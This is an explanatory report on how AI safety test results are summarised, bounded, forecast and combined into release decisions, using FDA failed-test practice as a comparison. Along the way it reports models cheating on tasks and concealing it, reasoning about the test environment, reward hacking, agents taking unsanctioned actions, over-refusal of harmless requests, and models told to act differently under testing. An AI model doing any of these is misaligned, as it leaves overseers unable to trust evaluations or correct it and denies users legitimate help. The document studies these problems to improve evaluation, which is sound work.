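The cheating is itself a safety finding, because it can show that the model breaks rules to get a result even when the attempt can't show whether the model is able to write a program. METR listed cheating and concealing misbehavior among the model's undesirable tendencies. A tester who deletes such attempts loses this evidence along with the bad scores.

### How drug makers handle a failed test

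Drug makers also test a product before release and lose money when it fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises them on failed tests in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). An out-of-specification result is one outside the limits set for the drug, such as a tablet with less than 90 percent of the stated dose. The guidance covers chemical tests and isn't binding, but the regulations behind it require an investigation of every such result, even when the company has already decided to reject the batch.

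The investigation begins in the laboratory. A supervisor goes through the method with the analyst, examines the raw data and calculations, and checks the instruments, if possible before anyone throws away the test solutions. If they find no clear error, the company reviews how it made the batch and may test more of the original sample, often with a second analyst. It has to set the maximum number of retests in advance, so that it can't keep testing until it gets a pass.

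The FDA allows a company to throw out a failed result only if it has documented an event in the testing that can reasonably explain the failure. A statistical outlier test doesn't meet this standard for chemical tests, because it shows that a result is far from the others but not why. If a company finds that an instrument malfunctioned, it must set aside all the data from the suspect period, including passing results. Under the same rule, a developer in the ten-run example that blamed the judge's update would have to rescore every run since the update, including those with a rate of about 1 percent.

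Averages can also mislead. FDA gives two examples for a drug that must contain 90 to 110 percent of the stated dose. In one, a first result of 89 percent is followed by retests of 90 and 91 percent. In the other, the results are 80, 85 and 105 percent. Both sets average 90 percent, which would pass. But the first set tends to confirm that the batch is too weak, and the second varies so much that the test may be unreliable. FDA wants the company to judge the batch by the individual results.

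Retests that pass don't cancel a failure either. If the investigation finds no cause, the failed result still gets full consideration in the release decision. The company may still release the batch. In FDA's example of when this might be reasonable, a first test gives 89.5 percent and seven retests give between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, the production records look normal, and the product's history and other tests agree with the retests. The company could then conclude that the first result didn't reflect the quality of the batch.

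In FDA's example, the seven retests use the same well-mixed sample as the failed test, so all eight results measure the same thing. The ten safety runs also include a single failure, but that run may have used a different serving configuration from the nine that passed. FDA treats tests of variation within a product separately, such as checks that each tablet contains the same dose. It says outlier tests should not be used there, because an extreme value may be an accurate measurement of an uneven product. The same reasoning applies to a model that behaves differently from one configuration to another.

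FDA's procedure is also one-sided, since it begins only when a result fails. The company doesn't investigate most passing results, although FDA urges caution about those close to the limit. Requiring a documented cause reduces the resulting bias but doesn't remove it, because errors that turned a failure into a pass may go unnoticed.

### How far the comparison goes

AI testers have an advantage over drug laboratories because they can keep every response and rescore it as often as they like, while chemical samples can decay or run out. However, every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a developer that rejects a model holds back the whole product, whereas a drug maker that rejects a batch can sell the next one. The developer therefore has more reason to look for an excuse to dismiss a failed test.

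FDA's standard of proof is harder to apply to AI. Drug companies must validate their test methods, so they know how much the results normally vary, and FDA expects laboratory errors to be rare. But AI safety scores shift with the judge, the harness and the wording of the prompts, and someone who looks hard enough will probably find an irregularity in almost any run. So an irregularity is a poor reason to discard a result unless the developer also shows that it caused the result, for instance by fixing it and rescoring the same responses.

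Unlike a chemical sample, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and a model that does this might behave well in every rerun but badly with users. Clean reruns are therefore weaker evidence for such a model than for a drug.

Oversight differs too. In a drug company, a separate quality unit must see all the individual results and approve or reject the batch, and FDA inspects the company. At Anthropic, an internal team criticizes the evaluators' report, and the chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision. METR is an outside reviewer, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this approval process didn't change its conclusions.

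If the developer in the example investigates and finds no cause, FDA's approach would give the 6.4 percent result full weight. FDA also tells companies to err on the side of caution when a failure remains unexplained. For a result more than four times the limit, that means holding the model back or testing further, even though the other nine runs passed.

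## How can rare failures be measured instead of averaged away?

The developer in the ten-run example at least has a bad result to investigate. But if each run has a one-in-ten chance of using the faulty serving configuration, about a third of ten-run tests would miss it. Tests of ordinary size nearly always miss rarer failures. Users will still encounter them, because a popular model answers far more requests than any tester can send.

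### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test runs n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million similar uses. The test can't distinguish that rate from zero. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If a few trials fail, the bound needs an exact calculation, which the release rule has to specify.

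Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate through testing alone. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites commercial aviation's design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Navaie offers the target only as an analogy, because AI lacks aviation's accident statistics and well-defined failure modes.

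The bound can also be too low. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings get the same verdict, then n is 300 and the bound is 1 percent. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. The rule covers only uses that resemble the test, so a test with 3,000 polite questions is weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone attacks it.

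### Summaries that keep the worst results

Even when a test finds failures, the summary statistic can hide them. In August 2026 the UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The median per run is zero, because 112 runs had none. The 10 percent trimmed mean is also zero, because it drops the 12 worst runs. The mean is 0.16 actions per run, which is low enough to seem harmless.

A more useful summary is that 8 percent of the runs contained at least one unsanctioned action, and those runs averaged almost two each. If the runs were independent, the long-run share could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent. The calculation counts runs instead of actions because an agent that oversteps once may be more likely to do so again in the same run. The share doesn't measure how serious each action was, so somebody still has to read the ten records.

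If testers grade severity, they can summarize the worst results directly. The maximum is the single worst result. A worst-k average is the mean of the k worst results, such as the worst ten. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst x percent of results, such as the worst 5 percent.

Two hypothetical models each give 1,000 responses, and a judge grades the severity of each response from 0 (harmless) to 100 (catastrophic). Model A gives 100 responses with a severity of 10, and model B gives ten with a severity of 100. All their other responses score 0.

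| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 10 | 100 |
| Average of the worst 10 | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 5 percent | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 10 | 10 |

The last row shows that CVaR can average a danger away too, if the share is much larger than the share of severe failures.

CVaR adds no information beyond the harmful-response rate when responses are scored only as safe or unsafe. If 1 percent of responses are unsafe, the worst 5 percent includes all of them, so CVaR, the average over that 5 percent, is 20 percent. This is the harmful-response rate divided by 5 percent. CVaR adds information only when responses are graded by severity or each prompt has its own failure rate.

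All of these summaries are noisier than the mean because they use fewer results. The maximum depends on a single result, which may be a scoring error. It also tends to rise as the tester adds runs. If one run in ten uses the bad configuration, the maximum harmful-response rate will be about 6.4 percent in 65 percent of ten-run tests and about 1.3 percent in the rest. With 30 runs, it will be about 6.4 percent in 96 percent of tests. A developer who does more runs therefore tends to get a worse maximum for the same model, so maxima are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

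The average of the k worst results is steadier than the maximum, but it also drifts upward if k stays fixed while the test grows. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) largely avoids this drift because it averages a fixed share of the worst results, but estimating it still takes a lot of data. The worst 5 percent of 1,000 results is only 50, and the worst tenth of ten runs is a single run, which makes CVaR identical to the maximum.

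### Tail scores for real models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare eleven models. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three AI judges rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers combined these ratings, giving extra weight to the harshest judge, into a harm score H between 0 and 1. They then converted it to a risk score:

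risk score = −ln(1 − H)

The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so an H of 0.9 becomes 2.3 and an H of 0.99 becomes 4.6. CVaR is the average risk score on each model's worst 5 percent of prompts, or about 45 of them. Two models had nearly the same mean:

| Model | Mean risk score (95 percent range) | CVaR, worst 5 percent (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |
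| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40 to 0.52) | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks slightly safer on average but more dangerous in the tail. The ranges overlap, so chance could explain the reversal. Using paired comparisons, Abhishek and colleagues could distinguish the models' tail risks in 44 of 55 pairs.

They claim in their abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but the published scores don't support this. Among models whose means are within 10 percent of each other, CVaR differs by at most about 13 percent. Ranking the models by CVaR instead of the mean only swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models with similar means therefore differed much less in tail risk on this test than the invented models A and B do. But the test was poorly suited to finding rare failures because it used only one answer per prompt. A prompt that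 draws a severe answer one time in 1,000 would almost certainly have looked safe.

The choice of summary made a larger difference for Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the corresponding base models. Their safety score covers ten kinds of harm, including self-harm, cybercrime and chemical threats. The reasoning models were less safe on every summary, but by very different amounts:

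| Summary of the ten kinds of harm | Safety gap |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.1 points |
| Mean | 2.9 points |
| Average of the worst five | 6.5 points |
| Average of the worst three | 8.2 points |
| Worst one | 11.3 points |
| Average of three that experts chose in advance | 6.1 points |

A developer who looked only at the mean would see a small decline and miss a decline almost four times as large on the worst kind of harm.

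Some of that larger gap may be noise. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for economic crime, copyright and self-harm are consistent with tests of about 35 prompts each. With 35 prompts and an attack success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 8 points, so picking the worst of ten such scores tends to select ones that chance made worse. The same selection affects the base models, so part of the bias cancels in the gap. The last row avoids this bias because the experts picked their three kinds of harm before seeing any results, and its gap is still twice the average. The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern, since a simple average over the twelve pairs of models in the paper's main results gives a gap of 4.9 points instead of 2.9.

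### Forecasting the worst prompt

The worst prompt in a test of 1,000 is probably milder than the worst among the millions that users will send. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe the steps:

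1. For each test prompt, find the probability p that the model will give a particular bad output. A tester can calculate this even if the output never appears, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which puts very small and moderate probabilities on a convenient scale.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of M prompts, assume that a share i ÷ (M + 1) of all prompts would score above the i-th highest.
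4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 ÷ n, which gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts in use.

Suppose a developer tests 999 prompts. The tenth-highest probability of the bad output is one in a million, the highest is one in 10,000, and the fitted line passes through both points. Extending it gives these forecasts:

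| How rare the prompt is | Probability of the bad output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Although no test prompt had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the bad output, the developer can predict that the worst of a million prompts will produce it about 7 percent of the time.

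The forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the test data. It is too low if scores rise faster than the line, or if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a better forecasting formula can't correct for the missing prompts when scores on common prompts carry little information about rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user messages with a toxicity label from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The bad output was a reply that opened with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and checked it on 2,050 others. The highest probability of the bad output among those 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast. They picked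 this example because its error was large, but the forecast required only about an eightfold extrapolation. A developer who wants to forecast ten million uses from 1,000 test prompts has to extrapolate 10,000-fold.

An offensive opening word is a mild failure, and all the messages came from one collection. Still, forecasts that tend to be too low are worrying in a release decision because they lead to false clearances.

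Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecast's error by training the model to fit the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small group that stands in for the test and a large group that stands in for real use. They then measure the forecast's error and adjust the model to reduce it.

Training a model to be more predictable can backfire, because the model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial, the squared forecast error fell by almost 90 percent while the model's highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main version of the method therefore ignores any correction that would raise a prompt's risk score. With this safeguard, training reduced the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for ordinary safety training on the same prompts.

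The results on real messages were more modest. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A later version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. That is reassuring for the password game, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the kinds of prompts used in its training. Developers also can't train a model on dangers nobody has thought of, so this training doesn't remove the main reason forecasts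 fall short.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A prompt can also look safe because its harmful answers are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once at temperature 0, a judge flagged its answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74 percent. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

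As with Best-of-N attacks, some of this increase may come from false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers would flag 63 percent of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge used here, StrongREJECT, has a lower false-alarm rate than that on ordinary refusals, although it performs poorly on jailbroken responses.

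Generating 10,000 answers per prompt is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They collect answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for how much more likely that version is to give them. To make the unsafe version, they add a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals that pushes it toward harmful answers, a technique called activation steering. The estimate for a prompt is the average, over all the sampled answers, of:

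harmful × ( probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe model )

Here "harmful" is 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model than from the unsafe version. The real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate uses 250 harmful answers, while sampling 500 answers from the real model would usually produce none.

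The estimate is correct on average but can be erratic. If one of the harmful answers were only ten times less likely under the real model than under the unsafe version, that answer alone would triple the estimate. Removing it as an outlier would be a mistake, because it is the harmful answer users are most likely to see. Angell and colleagues instead reduce the noise by tuning the unsafe version on a tenth of the requests, so that it produces harmful answers while staying close to the real model.

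They report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The lowest estimates are hard to verify because they were compared with only 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which at that rate would contain one harmful answer on average and none 37 percent of the time. They also left out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures.

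The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models but an outside tester of a closed model usually doesn't. Angell and colleagues also tested only fairly small models that answer a single message without step-by-step reasoning.

Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. The researchers had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate rose to 28 percent for the worst of the 25 rewordings.

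They then used the estimates from 30 percent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were accurate. This task was easier than the one where Schwarzer and Niekum found a shortfall, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The split was random across all 7,725 rewordings, so almost every request had versions in both groups, and the forecasts never covered a kind of request that was missing from the 30 percent.

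### Searching for severe behavior from the outside

Testers without access to the weights can still search for rare failures step by step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RARETRAP, which needs only the model's replies. It generates prompts from random numbers with the help of a second, open model, which gives every prompt a known probability. The search then works as follows:

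1. Send a batch of random prompts and grade the severity of each reply.
2. Keep the prompts with the most severe replies, for example the worst tenth.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and keep only changes whose replies are at least as severe as the cutoff from step 2.
4. Repeat with the new batch until enough replies pass the severity threshold of interest.
5. Multiply the shares from each step to get the overall probability.

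Suppose the tester keeps the worst tenth three times, and 20 percent of the final batch then crosses the threshold. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The tester can measure each share with a modest batch, even though the overall probability is small. Eshra and colleagues report that as few as 200 replies can be enough.

The search works only if the severity score rises gradually toward the failure. If replies are harmless until they suddenly become catastrophic, the early batches don't show which prompts are closer to the danger. A small first batch can also steer the search toward one kind of failure and away from another.

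Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to measure only replies that were far too long or repeated themselves endlessly. Such replies waste computing power but are not harmful in the way that weapon instructions are. They tested ten open models for both problems, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for excessive length. The probabilities varied substantially depending on which second model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled comparisons and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

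### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, a tester needs prompts that users actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and replaces the older model's last response with one written by the new model. The share of bad responses is a forecast of the failure rate after release, and OpenAI can check it later by measuring the same failures in real traffic.

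Williams and colleagues found that these simulations predicted failure rates in the GPT-5 series, and changes in those rates, much better than existing pre-release tests did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulations predicted trends correctly 92 percent of the time. Predicting a trend is easier than predicting a rate, and a developer that knows only that a failure is becoming more common can't tell whether its rate has passed the limit.

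Simulation can also reveal problems nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues say that reading the simulated responses would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking, in GPT-5.1 before its release. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

All of these estimates, from the 3/n rule to replayed conversations, assume that models behave the same in tests as in use. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behavior during evaluation. Replaying real conversations makes such hiding less likely because the conversations don't look like tests. In the simulations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real traffic.

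The approach works less well for agents, because a model that searches files or runs programs needs them to respond as they would have in the original conversation. OpenAI simulates the tools' responses, which Williams and colleagues call promising but difficult to make realistic. The replayed conversations also come from users of the older model. A more capable model may attract different requests, including from people who want to misuse its new abilities.

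Outside testers can do something similar with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat and got forecasts that were weaker but still informative.

Deployment simulation measures rare failures imprecisely, as Eshra and colleagues point out, because it still relies on direct sampling. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures in ten million conversations. That rate may be acceptable for rude replies but not for working instructions for a biological weapon. A developer could use importance sampling on the replayed conversations to find rare harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to realistic prompts. But sampling more answers won't reveal failures on dangerous requests that are missing from those conversations.

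## How should different safety tests be joined into one decision?

A developer that tests a model separately for harassment, fraud, self-harm and weapons has to combine the results into one decision about whether to release it. It can average the results, require the model to pass every test, or count how many tests the model passes. These rules can lead to opposite decisions even when every result is accurate.

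### One model under three rules

Suppose a model takes five safety tests, each with a limit of 1.5 percent harmful responses. Its rates are 0.4 percent for harassment, 0.6 for fraud, 0.5 for self-harm, 0.5 for privacy and 4.0 for chemical weapons.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4.0) ÷ 5 = 1.2% | Release |
| Average, 40 percent of the weight on weapons and 15 percent on each other test | 0.15 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) + 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.9% | Hold |
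| Pass at least four of five | Four passes | Release |
| Pass all five | One failure | Hold |

Under equal weights, four good results make up for the bad one. The weapons rate could rise to 5.5 percent before the average reached the limit. Counting passes is even more lenient, because the count doesn't depend on which test the model failed or by how much. A model that answered 40 percent of the weapons requests would still pass four tests out of five. Requiring a model to pass every test avoids this, but it would also block a model that reached 1.6 percent on the privacy test by bad luck.

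### What the weights stand for

With the other rates unchanged, the decision based on the average switches from release to hold once the weapons test has more than about 29 percent of the weight. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how many harmful answers about fraud are as bad as one about chemical weapons.

The weights also assume something about users. If the average is supposed to measure the harm that a typical request does, then:

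expected harm per request = sum over all kinds of request of ( share of requests × harmful-response rate × severity )

Each test's weight should be proportional to the share of requests it covers multiplied by the severity of a harmful answer. Suppose one request in 100 concerns fraud and one in 100,000 concerns chemical weapons. Weighting the two tests equally then means treating a harmful weapons answer as 1,000 times as bad as a harmful fraud answer. Some people would find that ratio far too low for a weapon that could kill thousands, but a developer that simply averages its tests adopts it without discussion. The shares can also change after release, and a person who wants weapon instructions will ask for them repeatedly, even if few other users do.

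Averaging in tests that nearly every model passes can also hide a large drop on a more informative test. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that averages five tests. On three of the four tests of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent, so these tests hardly distinguish the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average of 67 percent and still does. If a model's HarmBench score drops by 20 points and its other scores stay the same, an equal-weight average of the five tests drops by only 4 points.

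### The price of requiring every pass

Pass-all rules have a cost of their own, because each additional test is another chance to fail a safe model by mistake. If k independent tests each wrongly fail a safe model with probability η, then:

share of safe models that fail at least one test = 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ

At η = 5 percent, a developer would hold back 23 percent of its safe models with five such tests, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with twenty.

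The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a total limit of 5 percent, each test may wrongly fail only 0.25 percent of safe models. To meet that limit, the developer makes every test more lenient, which also makes dangerous models more likely to pass. Suppose a dangerous model's expected result on one test is three standard errors worse than a safe model's. If the test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models, it misses the dangerous model 9 percent of the time. After the correction, the miss rate rises to 42 percent. The correction is therefore poorly suited to release decisions, where wrongly clearing a dangerous model is usually worse than wrongly failing a safe one.

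Repeating only the failed tests has a similar effect. If a model must fail a test twice for the failure to count, and the two results are independent, only about 5 percent of safe models fail any of the 20 tests. But a test that misses 30 percent of dangerous models when run once now misses 51 percent.

More precise tests reduce both mistakes. Quadrupling the number of independent items halves the standard error, so the dangerous model in the Bonferroni example would be six standard errors away instead of three. The corrected test would then miss it less than 0.1 percent of the time. (This helps only with chance variation. A lenient judge stays lenient.)

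False clearances don't accumulate in the same way. If a model is beyond the limit only for chemical weapons, it will pass all 20 tests only if the chemical weapons test misses the problem, and the other 19 tests can't make that miss more likely.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

The 64 percent figure assumes independent tests. In practice, similar tests may miss the same flaws. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) works out how these shared misses affect a release rule.

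The model starts with a pool of candidates, such as the checkpoints from a training run. Each candidate is either good or bad by some fixed standard, and the tests detect this imperfectly. A candidate clears the gate if it passes at least r of k tests. The reliability of the gate is the chance that a candidate which clears it is good:

reliability = good candidates cleared ÷ ( good candidates cleared + bad candidates cleared )

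In Pollanen's main configuration there are 10 good candidates and 1,000 bad ones. Each test passes a bad candidate 30 percent of the time and fails a good one 5 percent of the time. If candidates must pass all of eight independent tests, on average about 6.6 good ones (10 × 0.95⁸) and 0.066 bad ones (1,000 × 0.3⁸) pass. The reliability, or the share of passing candidates that are good, is therefore 99 percent.

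To add correlation, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on each test:

hidden score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × separate part

Both parts are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the shared part once for all tests and the separate part again for each test. A candidate passes a test if its score is above a cutoff. The cutoff differs for good and bad candidates and is set to keep the error rates at 30 and 5 percent. For a bad candidate, a high shared part means its flaw is hard for this whole set of tests to detect. The latent correlation is ρ, and the tests are independent when ρ is zero.

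| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 99 percent reliability, if candidates must pass all | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | Under 10% |

The numbers rise steeply because the first few tests remove the bad candidates that are easy to catch. The remaining bad candidates have flaws that this kind of test tends to miss, so each further test removes few of them, while good candidates keep failing by chance.

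Allowing some failures helps a lot when the tests are independent. With 20 tests, a gate that requires 15 passes reaches 99 percent reliability and keeps almost every good candidate, while requiring all 20 would keep only 36 percent of them. At a correlation of 0.1, the gate must require 19 passes to reach 99 percent, and it keeps 74 percent of good candidates. At 0.3, no gate with 20 tests reaches that target. Requiring all 20 passes then gives only 86 percent reliability, but it keeps about 55 percent of good candidates, more than when the tests are independent, because accidental failures fall more often on the same candidates.

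A wrong guess about the correlation can badly mislead a developer. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 checkpoints, 10 of them good, and 12 tests. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2, which implies a reliability of 94 percent for checkpoints that pass every test. If the true correlation is 0.4, the reliability is 62 percent, and the expected number of bad checkpoints that pass every test rises from 0.4 to 4.3.

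These figures are calculations, and nobody has measured them in a real release process. The calculations assume that all tests have the same error rates, that a single shared factor links them, and that the correlation is the same for good and bad candidates. A developer can't use the correlation between benchmark scores as ρ. Benchmark scores are correlated partly because some models are better overall, whereas ρ describes the mistakes that tests share when the models are all good or all bad.

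The 100-to-1 ratio of bad to good candidates also has a large effect. By the same formula, if half the candidates were good, four independent tests would reach 99 percent. A developer with one nearly finished model may be closer to this case, though the tests would probably still be correlated.

Checking a gate directly would take an unrealistic amount of data. Pollanen considers a team that chooses among 20 gates and wants 95 percent confidence that its choice has 99 percent reliability in the main configuration. Even if the gate never cleared a bad candidate in the trial, and the team already knew that it kept at least 30 percent of good ones, the team would need to test about 221,000 independent models known to be bad.

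The most important assumption in choosing a rule is that every test measures the same standard. Pollanen warns that a count of passes does not justify waiving a requirement that is separately mandatory. A pass on the privacy test is almost no evidence about whether the weapons test was wrong. It therefore makes sense to require an acceptable result for each danger separately, but to allow an occasional failure among several tests of the same danger if the developer knows how often those tests err. Capability tests are an exception to this allowance, because a single genuine success shows that the model has the ability.

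### Do the tests measure one thing?

To apply such a rule, a developer has to know which tests measure the same thing, and the tests' names don't reliably show this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses test results to investigate the question. The four researchers, two of whom work at UK AISI, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items.

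Item response theory comes from the design of exams for people. It explains each answer by a hidden ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question:

probability of a pass = 1 ÷ ( 1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)) )

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates more able models from less able ones. On an item with a = 2 and b = 1, a model with an ability of 0 passes 12 percent of the time, a model at 1 passes half the time, and a model at 2 passes 88 percent of the time. On a test of harmful requests, the technical term "ability" means a tendency to refuse.

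The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Using the 134 models with complete scores, they then checked how few underlying factors could explain the differences. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Two factors explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent.

They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so SORRY-Bench adds little to HarmBench. Both had a strong negative correlation (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

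The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. It links TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, although their names don't suggest a connection. The third factor, contextual harm, rests mainly on AdvBench and a set of health questions. Those are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching responses for fixed phrases, so the scoring method may explain part of the link.

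Fonseca Rivera and colleagues see these results as evidence against using a plain average. When several benchmarks measure similar behavior, a plain average gives that behavior extra weight, and a model can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and one penalizes refusing harmless ones. A model that refused every request would be useless but would still average 83 percent on those six.

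*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise describes safety benchmarks as covering different harms instead of one underlying competence.

Even within one benchmark, a single score can hide differences in how a model handles different kinds of requests. Stewart and colleagues found that three separate abilities predicted unseen HarmBench results better than any single ability did. These abilities covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright ability was only moderately correlated with the other two (0.45 and 0.60), probably because reproducing a song depends on whether the model memorized it. HarmBench's 398 usable items include 56 on chemical and biological harm. A model could fail all 56, pass everything else and still score 86 percent, well above the average of 67 percent.

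Combining abilities into one overall measure can also create misleading differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, the two groups differed on 13 items. When the researchers instead matched the models separately on each of the three abilities, the groups differed on only one. The separate matching could have removed some real differences, so this doesn't show that there are none.

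### What a single ability score is good for

An ability score can reduce the number of test items needed, as long as it covers one kind of behavior. Software can estimate a model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard from about ten items by choosing each one based on the model's previous answers. The error is 18 to 34 percent lower than with ten random items. A developer could run such a test on every checkpoint.

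It can also reveal strange answer patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones, which may mean a model is behaving differently on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every item and sometimes only on certain ones. Checking the answer pattern caught at least 80 percent of the selective cases but only 35 percent of the uniform ones, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict model. The pattern check alone also flags 10 percent of honest models. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability score raised detection to between 94 and 97 percent. The researchers tested only models told to change their behavior, and a model trained to evade these checks might be harder to catch.

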